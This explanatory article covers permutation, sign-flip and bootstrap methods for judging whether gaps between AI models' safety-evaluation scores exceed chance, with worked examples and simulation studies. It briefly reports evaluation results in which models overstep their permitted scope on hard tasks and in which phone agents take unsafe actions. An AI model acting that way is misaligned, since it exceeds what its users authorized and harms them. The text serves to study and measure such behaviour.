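# Permutation and Resampling Methods for Comparing Models on Safety Evaluations

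## What does a gap between two models' safety scores measure?

A safety evaluation is a set of prompts or tasks, called items, that researchers give to an AI model to find out how often it does something harmful, such as explaining how to make a weapon or taking an action its user never authorized. The model's safety score is its average result over the items. To compare two models, researchers run both on the same evaluation and subtract one score from the other. Analysts use permutation and resampling methods to judge whether chance could explain the gap. They reshuffle the results between the models, or redraw them many times, whereas older tests rely on a formula.

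Developers base public claims on such gaps. In September 2026 OpenAI called its new model GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios, in an overview that compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One new test checked whether a model oversteps its permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI reported that Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Other gaps are much smaller. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. To interpret "somewhat," a reader first needs to know what the score counts.

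### What the score counts

In the simplest scheme, every answer is either safe or unsafe. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme and defines the safety score as the fraction of items that a model handles safely.

Classifying responses only as safe or unsafe sometimes hides a lack of capability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating agents on 684 risky moments from real phone use, such as a screen that demands payment before a download. It sorted each response into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. The agent AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro with 10.4%. But AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, against 62.0% for Gemini. In the other 71.5%, AutoGLM tapped somewhere irrelevant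 or otherwise failed to engage with the decision. Although AutoGLM can barely use the phone, a comparison of unsafe actions alone would rate it about as safe as Gemini.

A single score can also combine results on different kinds of item. HarmBench's 400 items include direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer text, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted material. A developer could therefore move the score by up to 25 points by changing only how a model responds to the copyright items. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether one underlying tendency to refuse could explain which of 81 models failed which HarmBench items. They found that it could not, because a statistical model with separate tendencies for the three kinds of item predicted held-out results clearly better than the best statistical model with a single tendency.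 Two models with equal HarmBench scores can therefore fail on different kinds of item.

Better statistics will not fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable scores, where the best models turn out to have trained on the website the items came from. A narrow error bar around such a score would be correct, but the conclusion that these models can code would still be false.

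### Few items, many of them related

Safety benchmarks vary widely in size. The six that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed have between 100 and 11,435 items, and the largest is a multiple-choice test. Evaluations of agents, which are models that act through tools over several steps, tend to be small. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, reports that existing benchmarks for a single domain had 10 to 30 tasks. They are small largely because the tasks take a lot of work to create. The AgentHarm team wrote every task by hand, because language models had produced unrealistic ones, and a second person reviewed each. For the phone study, people carried out planned tasks on real Android devices, taking about 75,000 steps in all, and the search for risky moments yielded 736 valid cases.

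A set also holds less information about a gap than its number of items suggests. Only the discordant items, where exactly one of the two models behaves unsafely, separate the models, and models now give few unsafe answers on several well-known sets. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three datasets in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety benchmarks. One of the three has 100 items, so an average model fails six to eight of them.

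Many items are also closely related, because a team can easily turn one good scenario into several. AgentHarm's 440 tasks come from 110 base behaviours, each in four versions: detailed or open-ended, and with or without a hint about which tool to use first. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 440 unsafe instructions and rewords them in 20 ways (uncommon dialects, technical terms, less widely used languages and so on) to obtain 8,800 more. According to *PsychoSafe* (2026), XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts that share their sentence templates with 250 harmless ones. A group of items with a common origin is a cluster. A model that refuses one item in a cluster will often refuse the others, just as a model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again.

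Items are also linked when one judge, a language model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, marks all of them. A judge that mislabels a certain style of refusal will do so wherever that style occurs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, on 141 safety items, the choice of judge contributed more uncertainty than the variation among items.

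### An exact count or an estimate?

Tang and colleagues give no error bars for their eight models on the grounds that the percentages are exact measurements on a fixed set of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 took the unsafe action in 54 of the 684 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 71. On this reading, the gap of 17 cases, or 2.5 percentage points, has no uncertainty.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from a different supposition. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, imagines that the questions in an evaluation came at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The score on question *i* is then

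$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is the chance variation from one answer to the next. The quantity of interest is the mean over the whole population. The observed average only estimates it, because another draw of questions would have given another average.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate. For *n* unrelated questions, it equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so an evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve it. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. This means that if researchers repeated the evaluation many times with fresh questions, 95% of their intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the interval's coverage. Intervals that are too narrow may have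 a coverage of only 80% or so, and readers can't tell this from the reported numbers.

In a significance test, the analyst assumes that the two models are equally safe and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equally safe. By convention, the analyst declares a difference when p is below 0.05. If the test works as intended, its false-positive rate, which is how often it declares a difference when there is none, is then about 5%. Power is how often the test detects a real difference of a given size. For example, if two models are truly unsafe on 35% and 12.5% of all prompts, and each answers a separate set of 40 unrelated prompts, a standard test will detect the difference only about two times in three.

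In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must also allow for chance in which items ended up in the benchmark. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The evidence comes from 22 language models on three capability benchmarks, but the distinction does not depend on what the items are about.

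A language model may answer a prompt safely on one occasion and unsafely on the next, so even its benchmark accuracy, the rate on a fixed set of items, remains uncertain until evaluators have put each item to the model many times. The counts of 54 and 71 unsafe actions are exact for the responses the phone agents gave, but a second run would give somewhat different counts unless the agents respond identically every time.

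The appropriate target depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the fixed set as the target in a few cases, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions, or a list of important open problems that people want solved for their own sake. In most evaluations, including nearly all safety evaluations, the questions are meant to measure a wider ability. Phone users, for example, are not expected to encounter exactly those 684 screens. Tang and colleagues also draw general conclusions, e.g., that models better at using phones do not reliably make safer choices. They base these conclusions on several consistent patterns, and explicitly not on marginal differences between neighbouring models, which is a defensible use of exact rates. A claim that Claude Opus 4.6 is safer on phones than Gemini 3.1 Pro would need an error bar.

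One sound objection to the interval is that its imagined population is a fiction, because nobody drew the phone cases at random. The team chose 700 of the 736 valid cases to reach a fixed size and cover the types of scenario, set aside 16 that it could not score automatically, and used only Chinese Android apps. An interval computed from such a set applies at best to further cases built the same way. It doesn't account for apps in English or for kinds of risk that the designers did not think of. But the objection applies even more strongly to a percentage reported without an interval, since readers will generalize from either.

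### The standard tests on an invented example

Consider an invented evaluation with ten scenarios, each in four paraphrases, which makes 40 items. Models A and B answer every item once.

| Scenario | Unsafe answers of A (out of 4) | Unsafe answers of B (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 in each | 0 in each |
| Total (out of 40) | 14 | 5 |

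A is unsafe on 35% of the items and B on 12.5%, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. Both models are unsafe on all four versions of scenario 5, and both are safe on 25 items. The other 11 items are discordant, with only A unsafe on ten of them and only B unsafe on one.

The textbook method for comparing two percentages is the two-proportion z-test. The analyst first pools the results, 19 unsafe answers out of 80, into a common rate $\hat p = 0.2375$. The gap, divided by the standard error that this rate implies, gives

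$$z = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}} = \frac{0.225}{0.095} \approx 2.36$$

and a p-value of about 0.018. The test relies on a bell-curve approximation, which becomes rough when there are few unsafe answers. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. Here the analyst takes the 19 unsafe answers as given, deals them out at random among the 80 answers, and calculates how often one of the models would end up with 14 or more. The result is p = 0.034, weaker than with the z-test but still below 0.05.

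In both calculations the analyst has thrown away a useful fact, namely that A and B answered the same items. For yes-or-no results the classical test that uses it is McNemar's. Miller recommends a method that works for any kind of score. The analyst takes the difference between the models on each item, $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$, and computes the standard error of the average difference $\bar d$:

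$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

With an unsafe answer scored as 1 and a safe one as 0, ten of the differences are +1, one is −1 and 29 are 0. The formula gives a standard error of 0.076, or 7.6 points. The 95% interval is 22.5 ± 14.9 points, or 7.6 to 37.4. Combining the separate standard errors of the two scores, as one must when the models answered different items, would have given a standard error of 9.3 points and an interval of 4.3 to 40.7.

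The reason for the improvement lies in how the variance of a difference breaks down:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

The covariance is positive when the same items tend to be hard for both models. If the set had by chance included a second scenario like number 5 instead of one of the easy ones, both models' unsafe rates would have risen by ten points and the gap would not have changed. An unpaired analysis counts this shared change as noise in each score, whereas in a paired analysis it cancels. Wang compares this to an exam, where a lead of 60% to 50% means more if both candidates sat the same paper than if one sat last year's, which may have been easier.

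Pairing helps more when the models tend to score badly on the same items. In the example, it removes a third of the variance. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Miller calls the gain "free" because it requires no further testing, but it does require item-by-item results, which a table of overall scores does not contain.

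For the phone agents, pairing could change whether the interval for the gap includes zero. Applied to the published rates, the unpaired formula gives an interval of −0.6 to 5.5 points for the 2.5-point gap between Gemini and Claude, which includes zero. Wang also reports a rule of thumb from benchmarks such as HumanEval that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. If that held here, using the standard error of Gemini's score would give an interval of about 0.2 to 4.8 points, which excludes zero. An analyst would need the case-by-case results to calculate the actual paired interval.

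Miller considers such formulas sufficient when an evaluation has a large number of questions, and sees no need for the bootstrap (redrawing the data with replacement many times) unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Forty items may not be a large number. A more serious problem is that every calculation above uses *n* = 40. The ten discordant items against A come from only three scenarios, and eight of them come from scenarios 1 and 2. A model that gives way to one wording of a request may well give way to the other three for the same reason. Miller offers a clustered version of the standard error for this situation. In the extreme case, where the paraphrases add no information, the evidence is three scenarios against A and one against B, out of ten. Few people would call that a clear result, yet the paired interval stays well above zero because the formulas treat the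 40 related items as independent.

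## How does a permutation test judge the gap?

A permutation test calculates a p-value for the gap from the evaluation's own results, whereas a z-test uses a bell curve. If two models are equally safe, the labels "A" and "B" on their answers are arbitrary. The analyst swaps the labels at random many times and counts how often this produces a gap at least as large as the real one.

### Flipping the signs

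When both models have answered the same items, swapping the labels on an item reverses the sign of its difference. Statisticians call this version the sign-flip test. It has four steps:

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each item to get the differences $d_i$, and compute their mean $\bar d$.
2. Toss a coin for each item, and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin shows heads.
3. Compute the mean again.
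4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of means at least as far from zero as $\bar d$.

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed the test in 1935, as Hemerik recounts in *Multiple Testing* (2026), and tried it on maize plants that Charles Darwin had measured in pairs, one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized. Hemerik repeats the calculation for six of the pairs. The crossed plant was taller in five of them and more than eight inches shorter in the sixth. The six height differences can have $2^6 = 64$ patterns of signs, and 44 of these give a total difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction, so the p-value is 44/64, or 0.69.

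This is a fair way to judge a gap. If the labels are interchangeable on every item, all 64 patterns of signs were equally likely. The real gap is then a random pick from the list of 64 gaps, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of items, and the scores don't have to follow a bell curve. Statisticians call such a test exact. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, attribute the general theorem to a 1952 paper by Hoeffding.

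Darwin's full data set has 15 pairs, so Fisher had 32,768 patterns to work through without a computer. Forty items allow about 1.1 trillion, and analysts usually take a random sample. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a Python library for comparing language models that goes through every pattern for up to 12 items and samples them for larger sets. With *B* random flips, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of flips with a gap at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

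The added 1 counts the real data as one more possible pattern. With 19 random flips, there are 20 gaps, including the real one. If the labels are interchangeable, the real gap will be the largest of the 20 at most one time in twenty, and the formula then gives p = 1/20. Without the added 1, the analyst would report p = 0 for up to one in twenty pairs of equally safe models. The sampled p-value also varies slightly from run to run. With 10,000 flips, a true value of 0.012 will usually come out between 0.010 and 0.014.

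The test goes by several names. E. J. G. Pitman developed permutation tests further in papers published in 1937 and 1938, and Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, presents the paired version to language-processing researchers as the Fisher-Pitman test. Gao, Sicilia and Shi note in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) that researchers in that field also call the test approximate randomization.

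### Yes-or-no scores and the smallest possible p-value

In the invented evaluation with 40 items, only A was unsafe on ten items and only B on one. The difference on the other 29 items is zero, and flipping a zero changes nothing. Only 11 signs matter, which leaves $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ patterns instead of a trillion. The real signs add up to 10 − 1 = 9. A total of 9 or more requires at least ten plus signs, which occurs in 11 + 1 = 12 patterns. Another 12 patterns give −9 or less, so

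$$p = \frac{24}{2048} \approx 0.012$$

The same number is the probability that 11 fair coin tosses will split 10 to 1 or more unevenly, which is what the exact form of McNemar's test calculates. Mitra explains in *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) that McNemar's test uses only the discordant items, which should split equally if the models perform equally well. For yes-or-no scores, the full sign-flip test and the exact McNemar test therefore always agree.

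Evaluation software often switches from the exact McNemar test to a chi-squared approximation when there are enough discordant items. Mitra's framework switches at 10 or more, and Chandrahas's library at 25 or more. On the invented data, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.007, or 0.016 with the usual correction for small counts. A computer can calculate the exact p-value of 0.012 instantly, so there is little reason to approximate.

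The p-value should also count permuted differences that tie with the observed one. Mitra describes the p-value of a general permutation test as the proportion of permuted differences "exceeding" the observed one. Taken literally, this would leave out every pattern whose total equals the real total of 9, so only the two patterns with all signs alike would count and the p-value would drop to 0.001.

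The coin tosses also set a limit on what a small evaluation can show. The strongest possible result from *k* discordant items is that all of them point the same way. Two of the $2^k$ patterns are that extreme, one with all plus signs and one with all minus signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^k} = 2^{1-k}$$

Five discordant items give 0.0625 at best, and six give 0.031. If A alone is unsafe on five items and B alone on none, the result cannot reach p < 0.05, even if the evaluation has a thousand items. When some items point the other way, the analyst needs more:

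| Items on which only the apparently safer model is unsafe | Items on which only the other model must be unsafe for p < 0.05 | Resulting p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

For graded scores the same floor applies, with *k* as the number of nonzero differences. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a protocol for judging small improvements in machine learning, allows a claim of improvement only if the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05 and a bootstrap interval lies above zero. It describes the test as conservative for very small samples and presents this as a safeguard. With five or fewer nonzero differences, though, no improvement can pass, however large. An evaluator who expects so few should collect more items or not run the test.

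Even above the floor, the possible p-values are far apart. Eleven discordant items that split 9 to 2 give p = 0.065, and the next possible split, 10 to 1, gives 0.012. With eleven discordant items, an analyst who uses p < 0.05 as the threshold will therefore declare a difference between two equally safe models only 1.2% of the time, rather than 5%. For six to twelve discordant items, this false-positive rate lies between 0.8% and 3.9%. The stricter test also misses more real differences.

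### Shuffling labels when the items differ

If the two models answered different items, there are no per-item differences whose signs can be flipped. The analyst instead pools all the scores, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the gap between the group averages. The rest of the procedure stays the same, including the added 1.

Fisher's best-known illustration, which Ritzwoller and colleagues retell, uses the same idea. A colleague claimed to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea had been poured first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk poured first, so someone who was guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70, or about 0.014.

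For yes-or-no scores, a label shuffle that goes through every possible assignment of the labels is equivalent to Fisher's exact test. It gave p = 0.034 for the invented evaluation, compared with 0.012 for the sign-flip test, which uses the pairing. The label shuffle is mainly a fallback for when the models were tested on different items or the published results don't include item-by-item scores.

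### When equal averages are not enough

Both tests are exact if the labels are interchangeable. But people who compare models usually want to know whether the average scores are equal, which is a weaker condition.

For yes-or-no scores on independent items from a wider population, equal averages are enough to make the permutation test exact. The probability that only A is unsafe on an item equals A's unsafe rate minus the probability that both models are unsafe, and the same holds for B. So if the two rates are equal, when only one model is unsafe on an item, it is equally likely to be A or B. The label shuffle is also exact, because two sets of independent yes-or-no scores with the same rate have the same distribution.

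Graded scores, and averages over repeated answers, can break this rule. Suppose model A answers every prompt unsafely one time in ten, while model B always answers one-tenth of the prompts unsafely and the rest safely. Both are unsafe 10% of the time. If evaluators repeat each prompt enough times to average out chance variation, the difference will be +0.1 on nine prompts in ten and −0.9 on the tenth. A random sample of ten prompts has a 35% chance of including none that B fails. All ten differences then make A look less safe, and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.002 even though the models have the same unsafe rate. The false-positive rate is therefore about 35%, falling to roughly 12% with 20 prompts and 9% with 40. Evaluators who record only one answer per prompt avoid this problem, because the scores are then yes-or-no.

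The exact guarantee for paired scores requires independent differences with a distribution symmetric about zero. The t-test requires more in small samples. According to Hemerik, it needs independent differences that follow a bell curve and all have the same variance. Symmetry matters less as the sample grows. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that the false-positive rate of a sign-flip test approaches the intended level in large samples, even if the scores are very skewed.

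Statisticians often repair permutation tests by studentizing, which means dividing the gap by its standard error and recomputing both after every shuffle. This has no effect on the sign-flip test. Reversing signs does not change the squares of the differences, so their sum is the same for every pattern. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation*, points out that dividing by the square root of this sum therefore leaves the p-value unchanged. The usual standard error varies from flip to flip, but it depends only on that sum and the size of the mean, so the patterns with the largest means also have the largest studentized means. The studentized test for matched pairs in *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) therefore gives no extra protection against the 35% in the example, and only more prompts will help.

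In the label shuffle, studentizing can make a large difference. Let A have *m* items and B have *n*, with score variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. The formulas in Ritzwoller and colleagues imply, for large samples with equal averages:

$$\text{true variance of the gap} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} \qquad \text{variance after shuffling} \approx \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{m}$$

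Shuffling swaps the two sample sizes in the variance of the gap, so each model's variance is divided by the other model's sample size. This is harmless if the sizes or the variances are equal. But suppose A has 50 graded harm scores with a standard deviation of 0.4, and B has 450 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true standard error of the gap is 0.057, but the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.024. If the true averages were equal, a two-sided test at the 5% level would still find a difference about 42% of the time.

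Studentizing removes this mismatch because the studentized gap follows approximately the same standard bell curve in the real and the shuffled data, whatever the variances. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) shows that the test is then approximately valid in large samples and stays exact when the labels really are interchangeable. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) warns that without studentizing, analysts may too often get the direction of a gap wrong, which in a safety comparison means calling the less safe model safer. Studentizing limits the chance of this error to half the significance level, or 2.5% for a test at the 5% level.

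### The sign-flip test against the Z-test

Gao and colleagues compared the sign-flip test with a paired Z-test, which relies on the paired standard error and a bell curve. They studied machine translation with 20 to 200 human-rated items, a range that is also common in safety evaluations.

The simulations used pairs of equally good systems to measure false positives. The differences came from symmetric distributions, some bell-shaped and others with more extreme values. Each setting had 10,000 simulated comparisons, with 1,000 random flips in each and a one-sided test at the 5% level. One version of the test used only the human ratings, and the other combined them with automatic scores, which were also available for 800 further items. A safety team would be in a similar position if people had checked a small share of the answers a judge had labelled.

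| Test | False positives, human ratings only | False positives, with automatic scores added (20 rated items) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired Z-test | up to 5.9% | 6.9% to 12.3% |
| Sign-flip test | close to 5% | 4.8% to 5.1% |

The Z-test did badly with automatic scores mainly because the researchers had to estimate its variances and covariance from few items. When they supplied the true values, its false-positive rate with 20 rated items fell to between 4.1% and 5.2%. With human ratings alone, the Z-test requires only one variance estimate and was nearly as accurate as the sign-flip test.

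On real translation ratings, the Z-test found more of the true differences, especially in small samples, because it has a lower threshold, which also gives it more false positives. With 20 rated items and no automatic scores, the mean only has to exceed 1.645 standard errors. The sign-flip test has a higher threshold because the flipped means scatter around zero instead of the observed gap, which makes their spread slightly larger. For bell-shaped data, its threshold is about 1.72 standard errors, almost the same as the 1.73 of a t-test, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated variance. A t-test would probably have matched the sign-flip test in the version with human ratings only, but the study did not include one. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that in large samples of bell-shaped data, the sign-flip test has essentially the same power as the best available test.

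The simulated differences were also independent, symmetric and finely graded, which are ideal conditions for the sign-flip test. With yes-or-no safety items, the test's false-positive rate would be below 5%, and it would miss more real differences.

### Related items and the size of the gap

For a few dozen independent yes-or-no items, the exact test is a better choice than a normal approximation. In the invented evaluation, the gap is almost three paired standard errors, which gives p = 0.003 under a normal distribution. The exact test gives p = 0.012, four times as large, and requires no additional testing or assumptions.

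But the p-value of 0.012 is correct only if the 11 discordant items, which come from four scenarios, behave like 11 separate coin tosses. If the paraphrases add no information, there are only four tosses, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. To allow for this, an analyst has to flip the signs of all items from the same scenario together. Halkiewicz describes an economic data set in which grouping by country left only three signs to flip, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.25 and no result could have been significant.

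Adding more flips cannot correct a judge's errors either. If the judge tends to mistake one model's style of refusal for compliance, the model labels are not interchangeable even when the models are equally safe.

A p-value also doesn't measure how large the gap is. Bestgen tested a system that estimates the strength of emotions in tweets, comparing versions with and without certain components over 20 random divisions of the data. In three of the comparisons for joy, the versions never differed by more than 0.018 in their correlation with human ratings. Yet the permutation test was significant in three, five and seven of the 20 divisions, so a researcher who used only one division would have reached a conclusion that depended partly on luck. Bestgen recommends reporting the difference with a confidence interval, which would have shown every time that the gap was small.

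An analyst can also use the sign-flip test to build a confidence interval for the gap. For each candidate gap, the analyst subtracts it from every difference and reruns the test. The interval contains the candidates that the test does not reject. This method suits graded scores better than yes-or-no scores. Yes-or-no scores give differences of +1, 0 and −1, which become 0.9, −0.1 and −1.1 after subtracting a gap of ten points. These values cannot be symmetric about zero, as the sign-flip test requires, so the interval is no longer exact.

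## Is a bootstrap interval wide enough when items are few?

In simulations, bootstrap intervals are often too narrow for yes-or-no results on a few dozen items. Many evaluators use these intervals to show how large the gap between two models could plausibly be. They redraw the evaluation's items at random, recompute the gap, and look at how much it varies. The method can seem safe for awkward data because it needs no formula and works for almost any score.

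### Redrawing the items

For two models that answered the same *n* items, the paired bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw *n* items at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items come up two or three times and others not at all.
2. For every item drawn, keep the two models' scores together.
3. Compute the gap between the models on the redrawn set.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times. The spread of the redrawn gaps estimates how much the gap would vary from one set of items to another.

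Step 2 keeps the benefit of pairing. If the analyst redrew A's and B's scores separately, an item that is hard for both models could count toward one model's score but not the other's, and the interval would be as wide as an unpaired one.

In the invented evaluation with 40 items, A alone was unsafe on ten items and B alone on one. Each item drawn therefore has a 25% chance of counting against A and a 2.5% chance of counting against B. The redrawn gaps centre on 22.5 points with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and the middle 95% run from 7.5 to 37.5 points. The paired formula gave a standard error of 7.6 points and an interval of 7.6 to 37.4 points.

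The two methods will agree this closely for any simple average because, apart from random noise, the standard deviation of the redrawn gaps equals the formula's standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. Miller observes that evaluators commonly bootstrap their standard errors, for instance with OpenAI's evaluation software. The example supports Miller's view that a simple average does not need the bootstrap, since thousands of redraws only reproduced a one-line formula. But it also suggests that the bootstrap will fail wherever the formula fails. For example, both methods treat the 40 paraphrases as unrelated. An analyst can avoid this problem by redrawing whole scenarios (a cluster bootstrap).

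### Percentile, BCa and studentized intervals

There are several ways to turn the redrawn gaps into an interval. The simplest, used in the example, is the percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those gaps.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples. One reason is that the bootstrap shrinks the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, or 5% with ten items. The other is that the percentile interval doesn't allow for error in estimating the spread, whereas a t-test does so by using a multiplier larger than 1.96. For ten bell-shaped differences, the two effects together reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 90%. Hesterberg's "expanded" percentile interval compensates by using more extreme percentiles, the 0.9th and 99.1th with ten items and the 2nd and 98th with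 40.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval moves the percentiles for a different reason. According to Mitra, it uses two correction factors. The bias correction $z_0$ depends on the share of redrawn gaps that lie below the real gap. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness, which the analyst estimates by leaving out one item at a time. The lower end of the interval is then the redrawn gap at the percentile

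$$\Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 - 1.96)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If both factors are zero, the result is the percentile interval again. In the invented evaluation, the redrawn gaps are slightly skewed, and the BCa interval runs from about the 3rd to the 98th percentile.

Ties can distort this correction for yes-or-no scores. About 13% of the redrawn gaps in the example equal the real gap exactly, and the figures above are based on counting half of these ties as below it. Counting none of them would give roughly the 1.4th and 95.6th percentiles, shifting the interval in the wrong direction.

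The studentized interval, also called the bootstrap-t, corrects for uncertainty in the standard error as well as for skewness. For every redrawn set, the analyst computes the standard error too, and records

$$t^* = \frac{\text{redrawn gap} - \text{real gap}}{\text{standard error in the redrawn set}}$$

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $t^*$ replace the usual −1.96 and +1.96. The lower end of the interval is the observed gap minus the upper percentile times the gap's standard error, and the upper end uses the lower percentile instead. In theory, the BCa and studentized intervals both approach the intended coverage faster than the percentile interval as the sample grows. But the studentized interval requires a usable standard error in every redraw, and the standard error is zero when all the differences in a redraw are the same.

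### Simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true rates, so researchers use simulated evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations with yes-or-no scores. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies bell-curve formulas for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent items), for a total of 80,000. They used percentile bootstraps with 10,000 redraws, so a shortage of redraws cannot explain the results.

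For a single model's score, they compared five intervals. Two were the ordinary formula and the bootstrap. The third, the Wilson interval, contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The fourth, the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every rate that an exact test would not reject. The fifth was a Bayesian interval, which starts with a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, updates it with the data, and reports the middle 95% of the result.

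Both the formula and the bootstrap produced intervals that were too narrow. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time for small sets, and still only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals are guaranteed at least 95% coverage, but they were wider than necessary.

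Zero counts show most clearly what goes wrong. Suppose a model gives no unsafe answer on 50 items. Every redrawn set also has no unsafe answers, so the percentile interval runs from 0% to 0%. The BCa and studentized versions cannot help, because all the redraws are identical and their corrections involve dividing zero by zero. The ordinary formula also gives 0% to 0%, since its standard error is zero. For the Wilson interval, the upper end with no unsafe answers is

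$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{50 + 3.84} \approx 7.1\%$$

and the Clopper-Pearson limit is the rate $\theta$ at which 50 safe answers in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$(1-\theta)^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx 7.1\%$$

A model that answers all 50 test prompts safely could still be unsafe on one prompt in fourteen overall. A bootstrap interval around the 0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra would be 0% to 0% whether the test had 20 cases or 20,000.

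If the true unsafe rate is 2%, about 36% of 50-item evaluations will contain no unsafe answers. In each of these, the bootstrap interval collapses to 0% and misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed about 64%.

In the paired experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew each model's true rate independently and correlated the two models' results, usually positively. The paired formula and the paired bootstrap again had coverage that was much too low in small sets. Only the Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the intended level. A simpler Bayesian version that ignores the pairing was a reasonable substitute, although its intervals were wider.

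### Did the simulation favour the Bayesian method?

One objection to this comparison is that the researchers drew the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. Under that condition, a 95% Bayesian interval must have an average coverage of 95% at any sample size, so the good Bayesian result was only a check on the calculation.

The objection does not explain the problem with the formula and the bootstrap, because the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals avoided that problem without using a prior. Bowyer and colleagues also repeated the experiments with true rates drawn from other distributions, clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, but kept the Bayesian method's original prior. For a single model, this made the Bayesian intervals too wide on the smallest sets. This error was on the cautious side and shrank as items were added. For paired comparisons, the Bayesian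 intervals' coverage approached the intended level at least as quickly as the formula's.

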